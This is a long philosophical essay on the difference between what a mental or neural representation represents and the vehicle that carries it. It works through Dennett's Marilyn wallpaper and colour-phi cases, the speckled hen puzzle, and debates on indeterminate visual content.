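# Representing detail and having a detailed representation: an error in theories of perception and in the reading of internal states

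## What is represented and what does the representing

A representation is a thing or state that stands for something else, as a map stands for a city. Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's *content* from its *vehicle*. The content is what the representation represents, that is, how things would have to be for it to be accurate. The vehicle is the physical item that carries the content, such as ink on a page, magnetised spots on a disk or the firing of a group of neurons. A vehicle need not have the properties it represents. For example, the word "long" is short, and a page printed in black ink can describe a red car.

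Nobody confuses content with its vehicle when the vehicle is ink, but the mistake is easier to make about minds because the vehicle is out of sight. A researcher can learn a good deal about content from a person's report of what she sees, but the vehicle is inside a skull or, for an artificial neural network, in millions of numbers that nobody can read at a glance. In *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1992) argued that cognitive scientists constantly make the mistake of inferring that the brain state behind a richly detailed experience must have as many parts as the experience has details. His best-known example is wallpaper covered with identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. A plainer one is a sentence about the moon's orbit, which represents continuous motion but is itself a row of separate words that do not move.

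Dennett was careful about how much this proves. Detail in an experience is not sufficient evidence of detail in the state behind it. The claim that the detail is absent from that state is stronger, and only experiments can support it.

The same separation exists in an adding machine. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that a device adds if one can map its physical states to numbers so that entering the state for *n*, and then the state for *m*, causes it to enter the state for *n* + *m*. The states are the vehicles and the numbers are the contents. The state for 900 only has to lead to the right next state, so it need not be larger than the state for 3 or have more parts.

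A vehicle sometimes shares a property with its content. On a colour slide, blue dye represents a blue sky. But anyone who claims such a match has to examine the slide, because the description of the sky could be the same if a file or a paragraph represented it.

### One scene in three formats

A vehicle's *format* is how it is organised to carry its content. Suppose a scene consists of a blue square in the middle of a white background, and a grid of 100 by 100 cells covers the scene, so that the square takes up 40 by 40 cells.

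An *array* has a separate value for each cell. Here the array has 10,000 values, of which 1,600 stand for blue and 8,400 for white. The bitmap behind a picture on a screen is an array. As Dennett points out, a bitmap is only a set of values, a recipe for making an image rather than an image itself, and nothing in the computer's memory is blue or square.

A *label* is one value that covers a whole region, as in painting by numbers. One entry gives the corners of the square and the code for blue, and another gives white for everything else, so a few numbers replace ten thousand. Dennett's everyday example is a compression program that divides a picture into regions of like colour and stores each region's boundary with a colour number. The compressed file can be exactly as accurate as the bitmap, because a program can still work out the colour of any cell by checking which region it is in.

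A *summary statistic*, such as an average or a spread, describes many items without describing each one. For this scene, the statistics might be that 16 per cent of the cells are blue and that the average position of the blue cells is the centre of the grid. Both figures would also be correct for 1,600 blue specks spread evenly over the whole grid, so the square cannot be recovered from them.

A change in the scene also affects each format differently. If one white cell turns blue, one value in the array changes. The labels either gain an entry for the speck or stay the same and become slightly wrong. The share of blue rises from 16 to 16.01 per cent.

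Dennett uses numbers for convenience, to stand for whatever magnitudes a brain uses to represent colours, such as firing rates. Brains do not store colours as numbers in registers, but we can still ask whether neurons represent a colour region by region or point by point, just as we can with files. For some colour illusions, Dennett left the answer to experiment.

### Explicit, recoverable and used information

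A program can look up the colour of any cell in the array, but it has to compute that the blue cells form a square. With labels, it can easily find the shape but needs a little work to find the colour of a given cell. David Marr (1982) built this trade-off into his account of representation in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*. He defined a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit, together with a specification of how it does so. His example is the number thirty-seven, which is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two, while binary does the reverse. Information that a notation leaves implicit can still be recovered with some computation.

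*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which compares what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation", treats the output of the retina as a classic example of useful information in an unusable form. The signals that leave the eye carry information about whether the thing in view is a cat, but no simple readout can extract it. Many stages later, in the inferotemporal cortex, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity can be enough, and neuroscientists then call the information explicit. The stages in between can at best preserve the information about the cat, but they increase how much of it a simple readout can extract. Whether information is explicit therefore always depends on what is reading it.

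A system can carry explicit information without using it. Baker and colleagues describe a person who watches a field of moving dots and judges which way the field as a whole is drifting. (The answer is a summary statistic, the dots' average direction, and there may be no single dot moving that way.) Parts of her nervous system may carry information about single dots and clusters of dots, and some of that activity may play no part in her judgement. To find out which activity matters, researchers have to interfere with it. In monkeys, interventions on a visual area called MT alter the animals' decisions in such tasks, which is a large part of the case that MT represents motion.

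Methods differ in which of at least three things they can show: that information is available in internal activity, that the brain uses it, and what format it is in. A *decoder* is a procedure that takes measured internal activity and guesses its content. If it succeeds, it shows that the information is available to a procedure of that kind, but not that the brain reads it. A failed decoder shows less, since the relevant activity may be too local or too brief for the scanner to detect. Interventions can show that the brain uses the information, but they often don't settle its format. For example, researchers have known for decades that a region called the optic tectum mediates the frog's snap at prey, but they still disagree about what its activity represents and in what format.

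### No agreed theory of representation

Researchers also disagree about what makes an internal state a representation. Baker and colleagues, seven authors from three fields, allow that no single concept may satisfy even all of them. The broadest usage counts any state that carries information about a thing as a representation of it. Usage in machine learning is similarly broad. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a representation as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation.

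The liberal usage leaves no room for error. Landau and Keren explain this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light sets off the state that dogs normally set off, the state correlates with both dogs and horses in poor light, so correlation alone gives no reason to call the response to the horse a mistake. Stricter accounts require that the information be in a usable form, or that the system use it. Many philosophers instead hold that a state represents what evolution or, on some versions, learning gave it the function of indicating.

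A scientist's view of representation may also differ from what she can support in print. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster where they stood on both. Some visitors thought about representation in terms of use but published in terms of something weaker, and nobody did the opposite. The poll was small and informal, but it is a reason to check which of these the experiment tested whenever a paper uses the word "represents".

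Egan responds that content is not part of the scientific explanation. In her *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she treats vehicles as real and content as a gloss, an informal characterisation that theorists add for their own purposes. For example, one mechanism in early vision receives light intensities at points in the image and outputs the rate at which intensity changes across it. The mathematical description, together with facts about what normally triggers the mechanism, explains how it contributes to sight. Calling its output a representation of an edge is still useful because theorists can then classify each output as correct or mistaken. But the gloss they choose depends on what they want to explain, so they can describe the same state in a frog as representing a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. Egan compares this with measurement, where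 we use the number 20 to describe an object's temperature in degrees Celsius without supposing that the object contains the number.

Realists about content disagree. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that uncertainty over exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends on the theorist's interests. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) argues that content is a genuine part of the explanation in some areas of cognitive neuroscience.

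Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, make a different complaint. Experimenters find vehicles by looking for activity that goes with some variable, such as a cue or a feature of the stimulus. They provisionally treat the activity as representing that variable, then revise their view of both. If experimenters rely this heavily on content to find the vehicle, Mace and Roskies see no good reason to place content outside the theory. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the variable helps determine the content but is not itself the content, and that a guess that helped someone discover a vehicle need not be part of the finished theory. Egan seems right about finished theories, but Mace and Roskies make the more useful point about research in progress, since people who search a brain with a content already in mind can easily attribute the structure of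 that content to the vehicle.

The distinction between content and vehicle holds whether or not content is a gloss, and a modest definition of "represents" is enough for this report. A state represents a feature if it ordinarily varies with that feature and the rest of the system uses the variation in judging, acting or reporting. The word "ordinarily" allows for mistakes. If nothing uses the variation, the state merely carries information about the feature. The definition leaves open whether content is a gloss and what format the state has.

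### Persons and parts of persons

People see things, recognise faces and judge distances. Scientists also write that the fusiform gyrus, a brain region, recognises faces, or that the early visual system judges depth. Descriptions of the whole individual belong to the *personal level*, and descriptions of the parts belong to the *subpersonal level*. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, traces this distinction to Dennett's 1969 book *Content and Consciousness*.

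Drayson, in *Psychology, personal and subpersonal*, uses depth perception as an example. To explain how a person sees that one object is nearer than another, vision scientists divide the task into parts. One process finds which points in the two retinal images come from the same part of the scene. Another measures the disparity between those points, and a third combines the disparity with the distance between the eyes and the angle of gaze to recover the three-dimensional layout. Each task breaks down into simpler ones, until only neurons firing are left to describe. The explanation never needs a part of the brain that sees depth as the person does.

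Max Bennett and Peter Hacker object to this whole practice, accusing cognitive scientists of ascribing to a part what belongs only to the whole. Dennett replied that parts of the brain engage in processes so much like guessing and deciding that stretching the ordinary words is justified. Drayson's example suggests a more specific defence. The capacities ascribed to the parts are different from and simpler than the one being explained, so the explanation doesn't ascribe the person's own capacity to a part of her. The same caution applies to what a person sees. Her report that there are many objects in front of her is evidence about her, but it doesn't establish how many of those objects any part of her brain represents individually.

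### How little the eye sees sharply

The wallpaper case depends on the fact that the eye sees only a small area sharply. In *Filling in*, an essay against Dennett, Churchland and Ramachandran report that sharp vision covers about two degrees of visual angle, roughly a thumbnail at arm's length. The fovea, a small pit in the retina, provides this sharp vision. Receptors are sparser towards the edge of the retina, so the eye delivers much less detail there. The eyes compensate by making a small jump every 200 to 300 milliseconds.

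On a wall three metres away, two degrees of the visual field covers a patch about ten centimetres across. A wall four metres wide and two and a half metres high contains about a thousand such patches. A person who glances at it for one second sees three to five of them in sharp detail, and would need three to five minutes of steady looking to see all of them sharply.

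## The wallpaper case and the argument built on it

Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and *Filling in Versus Finding Out* (1992) describe someone walking into a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. Within a second or so she sees that the wall is covered with identical Marilyns. In that time she can have looked straight at only a few of them, and away from the centre of her gaze her vision is too coarse to tell a Marilyn from a Marilyn-shaped blob. Yet she sees Marilyns all the way across the wall, not a few Marilyns surrounded by blobs.

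Dennett explains this as a generalisation. Her visual system identifies one Marilyn, receives no sign that the other blobs are different, and "jumps to the conclusion" that they are Marilyns too. It labels the whole region "more Marilyns" without drawing any more of them. On this account, the brain "just represents that there are hundreds of identical Marilyns" and does not contain hundreds of Marilyn-representations.

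Dennett does not deny that she sees the portraits, since they are on the wall and she is looking at it. Nor does he think that she works out the pattern by deliberate reasoning. In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), a reply to his critics, he compares the case with watching a dog walk behind a picket fence. We see a whole dog, although the fence hides strips of it, and he thinks the brain manages this without drawing in the hidden strips. He opposes the idea that the brain first paints them in and then uses the painted version as evidence that the dog is whole.

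### The moving spot and the moon's orbit

Dennett sets out the faulty inference most fully with a case about motion. When two small spots up to four degrees of visual angle apart light up in quick succession, people see a single spot move from one place to the other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. Kolers and his colleague Michael von Grünau tried it and published the result in 1976. Dennett reports that people saw a red spot start moving and abruptly turn green in the middle of its path. They reported this on the first trial, and they could mark with a pointer where the colour seemed to change.

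This is puzzling because the spot seems to turn green before it reaches the place of the green flash, and the brain cannot know that green is coming until that flash occurs. Goodman wondered how we could fill in the places along the path in advance. The neurophysiologist John Eccles went as far as to suggest that the self-conscious mind "plays tricks with time". A less exotic guess is that the brain holds the experience back until the second flash has arrived, then inserts some extra frames between the two, as a film editor might. Each of these responses takes for granted that there must be something in the brain for every stage of the journey. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

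1. It seems to the person that a spot moved continuously from left to right.
2. So something in her brain represents a spot as having moved continuously.
3. So her brain contained a continuous, or nearly continuous, series of representations of the spot at successive places.

Dennett accepts the first step. He also accepts that the second follows from it, on the ordinary materialist assumption that whatever seems so to a person has some basis in her brain. The third does not follow. The sentence "The moon goes round the earth in an elliptical orbit" represents continuous motion, though none of its ten words stands for a point on the orbit. Similarly, the brain could register both flashes and then interpret them as one spot that moved and changed colour about here. Since the interpretation comes after the second flash, nothing has to run backwards in time. Dennett considers the inserted frames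 unnecessary, because the editor would already need that interpretation to know which frames to insert. He adds in an endnote that evidence from reaction times contradicts the idea of a delay for editing.

Dennett (1996), in *Seeing is Believing*, makes a similar point about the order of events. Suppose somebody cuts a film into single frames and jumbles them. Splicing the frames back together would restore the order, but it is enough to number them and leave them jumbled, provided that whatever uses the order can compare the numbers. So a person's ability to judge that one event came before another does not show that her brain represented the two events in that order.

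The third step can still be true in particular cases. Dennett mentions the psychologist Roger Shepard's experiments on mental rotation, in which people compared drawings of objects made of cubes and felt that they were turning one object round in their minds. The feeling alone was not evidence that a representation passed through the intermediate angles, but further experiments on the timing of the process partly supported that idea.

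### Counting portraits and counting parts

Applied to the wallpaper, the inference starts from the fact that it seems to the visitor that there are hundreds of Marilyns. It moves on to the claim that her brain represents hundreds of Marilyns, and ends with hundreds of Marilyn-representations in her brain. The middle claim makes the argument look better than it is, because it has two readings. If we call her brain state *s* and suppose for simplicity that the number is exactly 400, they are:

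- *s* represents that there are 400 portraits.
- There are 400 parts of *s*, and each of them represents a portrait.

The number is part of the content on one reading and counts pieces of the vehicle on the other. Logicians call this a difference of scope, and it also occurs in ordinary speech. For example, "The headteacher wants to hire ten teachers" can be true even if there are no ten particular teachers she wants to hire, since she may not have met any candidates yet.

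Neither reading entails the other. The numeral "400" has only three digits, so a state can represent that there are 400 portraits without having 400 parts. Dennett asks whether the brain can represent twinkling without representing individual twinkles, and points out that his own essay repeatedly represents twinkling without representing any individual twinkle.

Having many representations of a thing can also fail to represent that there are many, and this failure is easier to overlook. A drawer of 400 prints of one photograph of Marilyn Monroe contains 400 representations of her, but its contents do not represent that there are 400 of anything. Copies represent a number only when somebody or something uses them in the right way. A shepherd's 400 notches can represent 400 sheep because he cuts one for each sheep, and a grid of 400 pictures can represent 400 portraits on a wall if each position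 in the grid stands for a position on the wall. So if a neuroscientist did find 400 Marilyn-representations in the visitor's brain, they would not by themselves explain why she sees that there are many. Some further process would have to respond to their number or positions, and such a process could also work from a single label.

### Three parrots and a file of 400 portraits

Dennett uses drawings of a parrot to show what it might mean to fill something in. The first drawing has only outlines, so it carries information about the bird's shape but not its colours. One can supply the colour information by colouring each region with crayons, labelling each region with a number, or storing a number for each pixel in an array, but only the crayons put colour on the page.

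Dennett suspects many people imagine that something like pigment must be present inside the head whenever a person sees a colour that is not in front of her. He calls this imaginary substance *figment*. His test case is neon colour spreading, an illusion in which some segments of a pattern of black or grey lines are bright red. People see a pink glow filling the space between the red segments, although there is no pink on the page or in the image on the retina. He suggests that one brain circuit picks out a bounded region and another supplies a colour, say pink number 97, as a label for that region.

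The obvious objection is that we see pink, not a region with a number on it. Dennett considers two readings of this objection. The first is that the brain may repeat "97" for every pixel of the region. This is a sensible hypothesis, and experiments can compare it with the hypothesis of a single label. He says, for instance, that it would be impressive if the colour turned out to spread slowly outwards from the red lines. The second is that the numbers must at some point turn back into pink. This is a demand for figment, and it can be rejected without an experiment because a bitmap contains no more pink than a label does.

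A bitmap can take far more storage than a label. Suppose the wall has 400 identical portraits in 20 rows of 20, and a camera records each one at 200 by 200 pixels with 8 bits per pixel. One portrait takes 200 × 200 × 8 = 320,000 bits, so an array of the whole wall takes 128 million bits. A programmer could instead store one portrait and a rule to repeat it 20 times across and 20 times down. The rule needs fewer than 100 bits, so the file is about 400 times smaller.

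The small file loses no information. To find the value of any pixel, a program divides its column number and its row number by 200, keeps the two remainders, and looks up that position in the stored portrait. For the pixel in column 3,050 and row 1,210 (counting from zero), the remainders are 50 and 10. The value found there matches the one in the full array, and the two files agree on all 16 million pixels. A person holding a print of the wall could not tell which file it came from, or whether the printer's software had briefly expanded the small file into a full array before printing.

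A description can be shorter still if it leaves out some detail. The words "400 identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe" take only a few hundred bits, but nobody could redraw the portrait from them. Dennett says that the brain labels a region "more Marilyns", but he doesn't specify what the label refers to. The label might work like the rule in the file and point back to a detailed representation of the portrait at the centre of gaze, or it might point to something much vaguer.

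The saving depends on the portraits being the same. If one of them had a moustache covering 100 pixels, the file would need an exception for each of those pixels, with 24 bits for its position and 8 for its value, or 3,200 bits in all. If every portrait differed from the others at random, no rule would be much shorter than the array. A compression program compares all 400 portraits before it replaces them with a rule, so the rule is correct. On Dennett's account, however, the visitor's visual system applies its rule to portraits that it has never examined in detail, so her label is a guess. It is usually a good one, but it could be false if the printer had altered some of those portraits.

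### How certain is it that the copies are absent?

All of this shows that the visitor's brain could do without detailed copies of the portrait. Dennett goes further and calls it "a virtual certainty" that her brain contains no high-resolution bitmaps that reproduce the portrait like photocopies. In *Finding out about filling-in*, a long review of the evidence from vision science, Pessoa, Thompson and Noë (1998) separate Dennett's conceptual points from his empirical ones, and this claim is empirical.

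Dennett usually marks the difference himself. He describes admiring a painting of Dresden by the eighteenth-century artist Bernardo Bellotto, especially the tiny people crossing a distant bridge, who each seemed to have a costume and a posture. When he leaned in, he found that every person was a dab of paint, with no hands, hats or feet. He doubts very much that his brain produced representations of the missing hats and feet, but he says that this too is an empirical question.

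It is less clear what Dennett thinks the brain does instead. Pessoa and colleagues find two different accounts in his writings. Sometimes the brain attaches a label to a region, and sometimes it has no representation of the region at all and ignores the lack, as he suggests for the blind spot in each eye. Byrne (1998), in *Dennett versus Gibson*, replied that Pessoa and colleagues misinterpret some of what Dennett says about filling-in. On the wallpaper, at least, Dennett says plainly enough that the brain labels the region.

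Dennett's claim is also limited to sharp copies of Marilyn. The eye does respond separately to the different blobs, and the early visual system may well produce hundreds of separate responses to hundreds of portrait-sized patches, none of them detailed enough to be a response to Marilyn in particular. That would be compatible with everything he says about the wallpaper.

Dennett supports the claim with his Thrifty Producer Principle, which is that it makes no sense to put effort into making something that will never have a viewer. Once the visual system has concluded that the wall is covered with Marilyns, there is no little spectator in the head who needs a picture of the wall to reach that conclusion again. This is a good reason not to explain sight by positing a picture for an inner viewer, but a much weaker reason to believe that the copies are absent.

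One problem with the principle is that a brain process can use a copy without being a spectator. For example, detailed expectations about the edge of the wall might help the visual system check its input when the eyes next move there. The principle cannot settle whether any process uses these expectations, because that is part of what we want to find out.

Another problem is that storage is only one of the resources a system uses. In the storage example, the rule takes 1/400 as many bits as the array, but a computer that shows the wall on a screen must still supply a value for all 16 million pixels. In a brain, the neurons that cover the edge of the visual field are already there and active, whatever is on the wall. Changing what they do might take few extra resources, while a mechanism that stores and applies rules would need resources of its own. Dennett himself says in an endnote only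 that refraining from filling in "sometimes" takes fewer resources. He also describes how the brain could copy with few resources, by sending the input from one small region to two places, so that it stands both for its own region and for an adopted one. He calls this duplication and says that the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran had found it in another of the senses, in people with phantom limbs.

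Preferring a simple theory of the brain is easily confused with believing that the brain itself is economical. Pessoa and colleagues point out that Floyd Ratliff and Lawrence Sirovich had argued in 1978, well before Dennett, that a uniform appearance does not logically require a process that fills it in. Ratliff and Sirovich added that theorists should assume such a process only if physiological evidence for it appears. This is sensible advice about what to believe in the meantime, but it doesn't show that the brain is built economically, and Ratliff and Sirovich said explicitly that reasoning alone could not rule the process out.

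A better reason to doubt that sharp copies exist is that the maps of the visual field in the early visual cortex have far fewer neurons per degree at the edge of the field than at the centre, which leaves little room at the edge for a sharp portrait. Copies could exist elsewhere in the brain, but anyone who believes in them has to say where they are and what they do. Dennett is probably right about the wallpaper, but his argument did not justify the words "virtual certainty". A year later he was more careful. He conceded that he thinks like a computer engineer, called this a risky but fine way of generating hypotheses, and granted that such hunches need confirmation.

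### A test by effects

In the same reply, Dennett suggests getting the confirmation by looking for effects that would occur only if the brain had represented the intermediate detail as well as the conclusion. He says the detail "would have to be there to explain some effect", and that it isn't enough for it to seem to be there.

Dennett's model is an experiment by the vision scientist Bela Julesz, who made pairs of squares filled with random dots. The squares in each pair were identical except that a patch of dots in one was shifted slightly to the side. Either square alone looks like random dots, but when each eye sees one of the squares, the patch appears at a different depth from the rest. The brain can find the shift only by matching dots in one square with dots in the other, so information about the individual dots must survive until the signals from the two eyes meet. According to Dennett,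 researchers had previously thought that the brain discards the individual dots before then and keeps only something like "more random dots over here", but that description would fit both squares whether or not anyone had shifted a patch.

Pessoa and colleagues quote the test and note that vision scientists had already been looking for effects of this kind. They also caution that a single failure to find an aftereffect of some detail cannot establish that the detail is absent, because it may be present at a later stage of processing than the one that produces the aftereffect. Finding the aftereffect, however, can establish that the detail is there.

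A simpler experiment also fails to settle the matter, but for a different reason. Suppose the printer adds a moustache to one Marilyn far from where the visitor is looking, and she reports that all the portraits are the same. Her mistake shows that the moustache did not affect her report, but not whether her brain duplicated the face she saw clearly. She would miss the moustache if her brain had only a label for that region. She would also miss it if her brain made hundreds of sharp copies of the portrait at the centre of her gaze, because that portrait has no moustache and neither would the copies. And she might miss it if some part of her visual system registered the moustache but the information never reached her judgement.

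Dennett also proposes varying the wallpaper, but to learn how readily vision generalises and under what conditions. Researchers would make the irregularities larger until people noticed them. He compares this to children's puzzles that involve finding the two identical clowns in a row of clowns that all look the same, which usually takes a while.

To tell copies from a label, an experimenter would need a detail that only the central portrait has, and an effect of that detail elsewhere. She might draw slanted lines on the central portrait, leave them off the portraits at the edge, and then find conditions in which people still see slanted lines everywhere. (The uniformity illusion, in which the edge of a display comes to look like its centre, suggests that such conditions exist.) After someone has looked at real slanted lines for a while, upright lines in the same place seem to tilt the other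 way. If upright lines at the edge also seemed to tilt, although no slanted lines had ever appeared there, then something at the edge would have had the effect of slanted lines. A label for the whole region would give no obvious reason to expect this tilt.

### Judging and seeming

Dennett ties the wallpaper argument to a more contentious view about consciousness. He rejects an argument for inner appearances that starts from the harmless claim that if something seems red to a person, a real event of its seeming red to her must occur. The middle step is that this event can't just be her judging that something seems red, because judging that a thing seems red is different from its really seeming red. The conclusion is that she must base her judgement on something further, an inner appearance of red. Dennett objects to the middle step. He can understand someone who insists that a thing really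 seems pink to her and that she isn't just saying so, because she is telling us that she is sincere, but not someone who insists that it really seems pink and that she isn't just judging that it does. He thinks there is no difference between a thing's really seeming pink to her and her judging that it does, or at least that anyone who believes in one has to explain it.

Many philosophers think that there is such a difference. Carman (2007), in *Dennett on seeming*, calls it implausible to reduce the way things appear to the senses to judgements about them. Carman thinks the reports that Dennett relies on show that small-scale appearances are hard to pin down in concepts, not that there are no appearances apart from judgements. A familiar illusion seems to favour Carman. Two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with tails, still look unequal to a person who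 has measured them and firmly believes that they are equal. But Dennett does not restrict judging to considered belief. He describes perception as many small, quick acts of interpretation spread across the brain, which he calls "micro-takings". One of these could represent the lines as unequal while the person believes otherwise. Much of the dispute depends on whether a micro-taking is still a judgement in any ordinary sense.

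The argument about the wallpaper does not depend on whether Carman or Dennett is right about seeming. If Carman is right, the visitor has a sensory appearance of hundreds of Marilyns in addition to any judgement. Something in her brain must carry that appearance, but the appearance does not reveal whether the carrier is an array, a label or something else. If Dennett is right, its seeming to her that there are hundreds of Marilyns is only a judgement, but that judgement could still rest on a state with hundreds of parts. Dennett himself says that there is no upper limit to how rich a proposition's content can be, so calling her state a judgement does not make it sparse. To infer from her experience that there are hundreds of copies in her brain, one would also have to assume that a brain state must match the experience it supports part for part, and neither theory implies this.

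## Whether one can see many things without seeing a definite number

The wallpaper argument supposed, for simplicity, that the wall had exactly 400 portraits. Someone who glanced at it for a second would report seeing "hundreds" or "lots", not 400. Her experience itself may leave the number open, in which case philosophers call its content *indeterminate*. We therefore have to ask separately how many portraits are on the wall, what number (if any) her experience represents, and how many parts her brain state has. The answers might be 400, "hundreds", and a number that nobody knows.

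### The speckled hen

Philosophers were arguing about such cases fifty years before Dennett's wallpaper example. In *The Foundations of Empirical Knowledge* (1940), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer described seeing as direct awareness of *sense-data*, which are appearances rather than physical things. On this account, someone who looks at a speckled hen is directly aware of a speckled appearance. Gilbert Ryle asked Ayer how many speckles the appearance has. Suppose an observer glances once, in good light, at a hen with 27 speckles on the side facing her. The hen doesn't appear to her to have exactly 27 speckles, or any other definite number.

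Ayer answered that the appearance has many speckles but no definite number of them. This fits the assumption that sense-data are exactly as they appear, but it makes them strange objects, since nothing else can have many spots without having a particular number of them. David Hume had already ruled out such objects in the eighteenth century, insisting that whatever comes before the mind in sensation has a definite degree of quantity and quality (quoted in Stazicker 2018, *The Visual Presence of Determinable Properties*). The alternative is that the appearance has exactly 27 speckles and the observer fails to notice this, which would mean that an appearance can have features that do not appear.

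Roderick Chisholm published the problem in 1942. He thought our failure to notice some features was a less serious difficulty than the fact that "we are unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do ..." (quoted in Futility Closet's *Certainty*, 2024). An observer might notice every speckle and still get the total wrong. This mattered to philosophers such as C. I. Lewis, who hoped to base our knowledge of the world on judgements about immediate experience because they thought such judgements were certain.

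The problem arises because a sense-datum is supposed to be both an item that exists and the way the hen appears. An existing item must have a definite number of parts, but the way the hen appears need not include a number. If we separate vehicle from content, nothing has to be both. A brain state involves a definite number of neurons even if it does not represent how many speckles the hen has. This also makes Chisholm's difficulty less severe. If the observer's experience does not represent a number, she is going beyond it when she guesses 35, rather than misreading it.

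Philosophers still disagree about what she sees. Nanay (2009), in *How speckled is the hen?*, compares two answers. Michael Tye says that she sees all the speckles but not each individual speckle, which is why she does not see the hen as having 27. He must therefore deny that seeing all of a group of things entails seeing each of them. Fred Dretske says that she does see each of the 27 speckles. In his view, being aware of the number means being aware of the fact that there are 27, and a person can see all the speckles without being aware of that fact.

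Nanay thinks Tye and Dretske are each right about some cases, and uses a flock of geese to show this. From very far away the flock is a dark cloud, and the observer sees no geese. When it comes a little closer, she sees dots but cannot keep her eyes on any one, as with the "snow" on an untuned television. This is the case Tye describes. When the flock is closer still, she can attend to any goose and follow it, though she has not counted them, and Dretske's description fits better. If there are only five geese and they are right in front of her, she can see that there are five. So seeing each goose and seeing how many there are depend on different conditions.

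In *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, Munton traces the expectation that the experience contains a definite number to a "pictorialist" assumption. On this assumption, we see a general feature, such as being speckled, only by seeing more specific ones, such as a speckle here and another there. She replies that vision often starts from uncertainty and can acquire general information without the specific information. If she is right, an observer may see many speckles without the visual system ever having registered how many there are.

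### The phenomenological fallacy

U. T. Place offered an earlier and more general diagnosis of Ryle's puzzle in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956). Place wanted to show that consciousness could be a process in the brain. One obstacle was that a person who looks away from a bright light may report a green after-image, although a surgeon who opened her skull would find nothing green. Place replied that this is a problem only for people who commit the *phenomenological fallacy* of assuming that someone who describes how things look to her is describing the actual properties of objects on a sort of television screen inside her.

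According to Place, we first learn to describe the things around us, and then describe our experiences by reference to them. Someone who reports a green after-image is reporting the sort of experience that people normally have when looking at a green patch of light. The word "green" identifies the sort of experience, and does not imply that anything inside the person is green. Someone who asks how many speckles there are on the appearance makes a similar mistake about number, by treating a description of how the hen looks as a description of an inner hen.

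Dennett's complaint about figment is close to Place's, but his point about the wallpaper also applies to people who already accept Place's argument. A neuroscientist may be quite sure that nothing in the brain is green or shaped like Marilyn Monroe, and still assume that the brain has one colourless code for each portrait on the wall. Unlike Place's argument, Dennett's gives her a reason to reconsider that assumption.

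### The tiger's stripes

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett used indeterminacy to argue against mental images. He asked the reader to imagine a tiger and say how many stripes it has. If imagining were having a picture in the mind, he argued, the picture would show a definite number of stripes, and we could narrow it down by asking whether there were more than ten or fewer than twenty. Most people find that such questions have no answer. A description can leave the number out, since it may contain only the words "numerous stripes". Dennett concluded that imagining and seeing are more like describing than like picturing. A person who sees a real tiger may be able to go back and count its stripes, but she is then counting stripes on the tiger, not on an image.

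The American philosopher Ned Block replied in *The Photographic Fallacy in the Debate about Mental Imagery* (1983). The fallacy is to assume that all pictures represent things the way sharp photographs do. Many pictures leave details unspecified. A stick figure represents a person without representing her as fat or thin, dressed or undressed. An artist can suggest a tiger's coat with a few quick strokes, and even if there are exactly fourteen strokes, the drawing does not represent the tiger as having fourteen stripes. So the fact that an imagined tiger has no definite number of stripes does not show that the imagining is like a sentence.

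Block's point holds even for an array, the format that seems least able to leave anything indefinite. Suppose that a coarse array records what share of each two-centimetre square of the hen is dark. A value of 12 per cent means that 48 of the square's 400 square millimetres are dark, which could be one speckle of 48 square millimetres or four of 12. Nobody could work out the number of speckles from the array, even though every cell has an exact value. Blurred photographs leave numbers indefinite in much the same way.

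Block seems clearly right about this. His reply also shows that Dennett, in 1969, inferred the format of the vehicle (a description) from a feature of the content (no definite number of stripes). Two decades later, Dennett warned cognitive scientists against inferring the properties of the vehicle from the content. That warning applies to sparse experiences as much as to rich ones. An experience that leaves out the number of stripes might depend on a label, a coarse array, or a detailed array that the rest of the brain uses only in part.

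### Can the look of a thing be indeterminate?

Indeterminate content is easy to accept in a sentence but harder to accept in vision, because things look definite. Block, who also holds that experience contains more than people can report, developed this worry in *Attention and Mental Paint* (2010). He argues against *representationism*, the view that how an experience feels depends entirely on its content.

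The argument starts from experiments by Marisa Carrasco and her colleagues. People keep their eyes on a central point while a dot flashes to one side and draws their attention there. Two small striped patches then appear, one on each side, and each person reports the tilt of the patch with the higher contrast (the greater difference between light and dark stripes). When attention is at the centre, a patch with 22 per cent contrast looks fainter than one with 28 per cent. When the dot has drawn attention to the 22 per cent patch, the two look equal. A bias towards choosing the side with the dot probably doesn't explain this, because the effect was just as large when people had to report on the patch with the lower contrast, and it disappeared when the delay after the dot grew from 53 to 500 milliseconds, by which time that sort of attention has faded.

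So the same patch can look different depending on where a person attends. Block argues that neither appearance is an illusion. Attention spreads unevenly across the visual field, and its amount changes with whatever else the person is doing, such as talking on the phone. He sees no good reason to treat one distribution of attention as the one that reveals the patch's true contrast. If both experiences are accurate but different, a representationist has to give them different contents that are both true of a 22 per cent patch. These contents could be ranges, such as "16 to 28 per cent" when attention is at the centre and "22 to 34 per cent" when it is on the patch.

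Block objects that the patch does not look like a range of contrasts. It need not look fuzzy, and people can detect differences in contrast of about two percentage points, so a twelve-point range includes contrasts that look plainly different from one another. He compares this to the suggestion that something might look "rectangular or triangular or circular", which is not one way for a thing to look. He accepts that the experience has an indeterminate content but denies that this content determines how the patch looks.

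In *Attention and the Indeterminacy of Visual Experience* (2011), Stazicker defends the view that Block rejects. He appeals to the difference between *determinable* properties and the more specific properties that fall under them. Crimson, for example, falls under red, and being 100 feet long falls under being 90 to 110 feet long. A single object has many determinable properties at once, so attention can change which of them a person experiences without the object changing and without any illusion.

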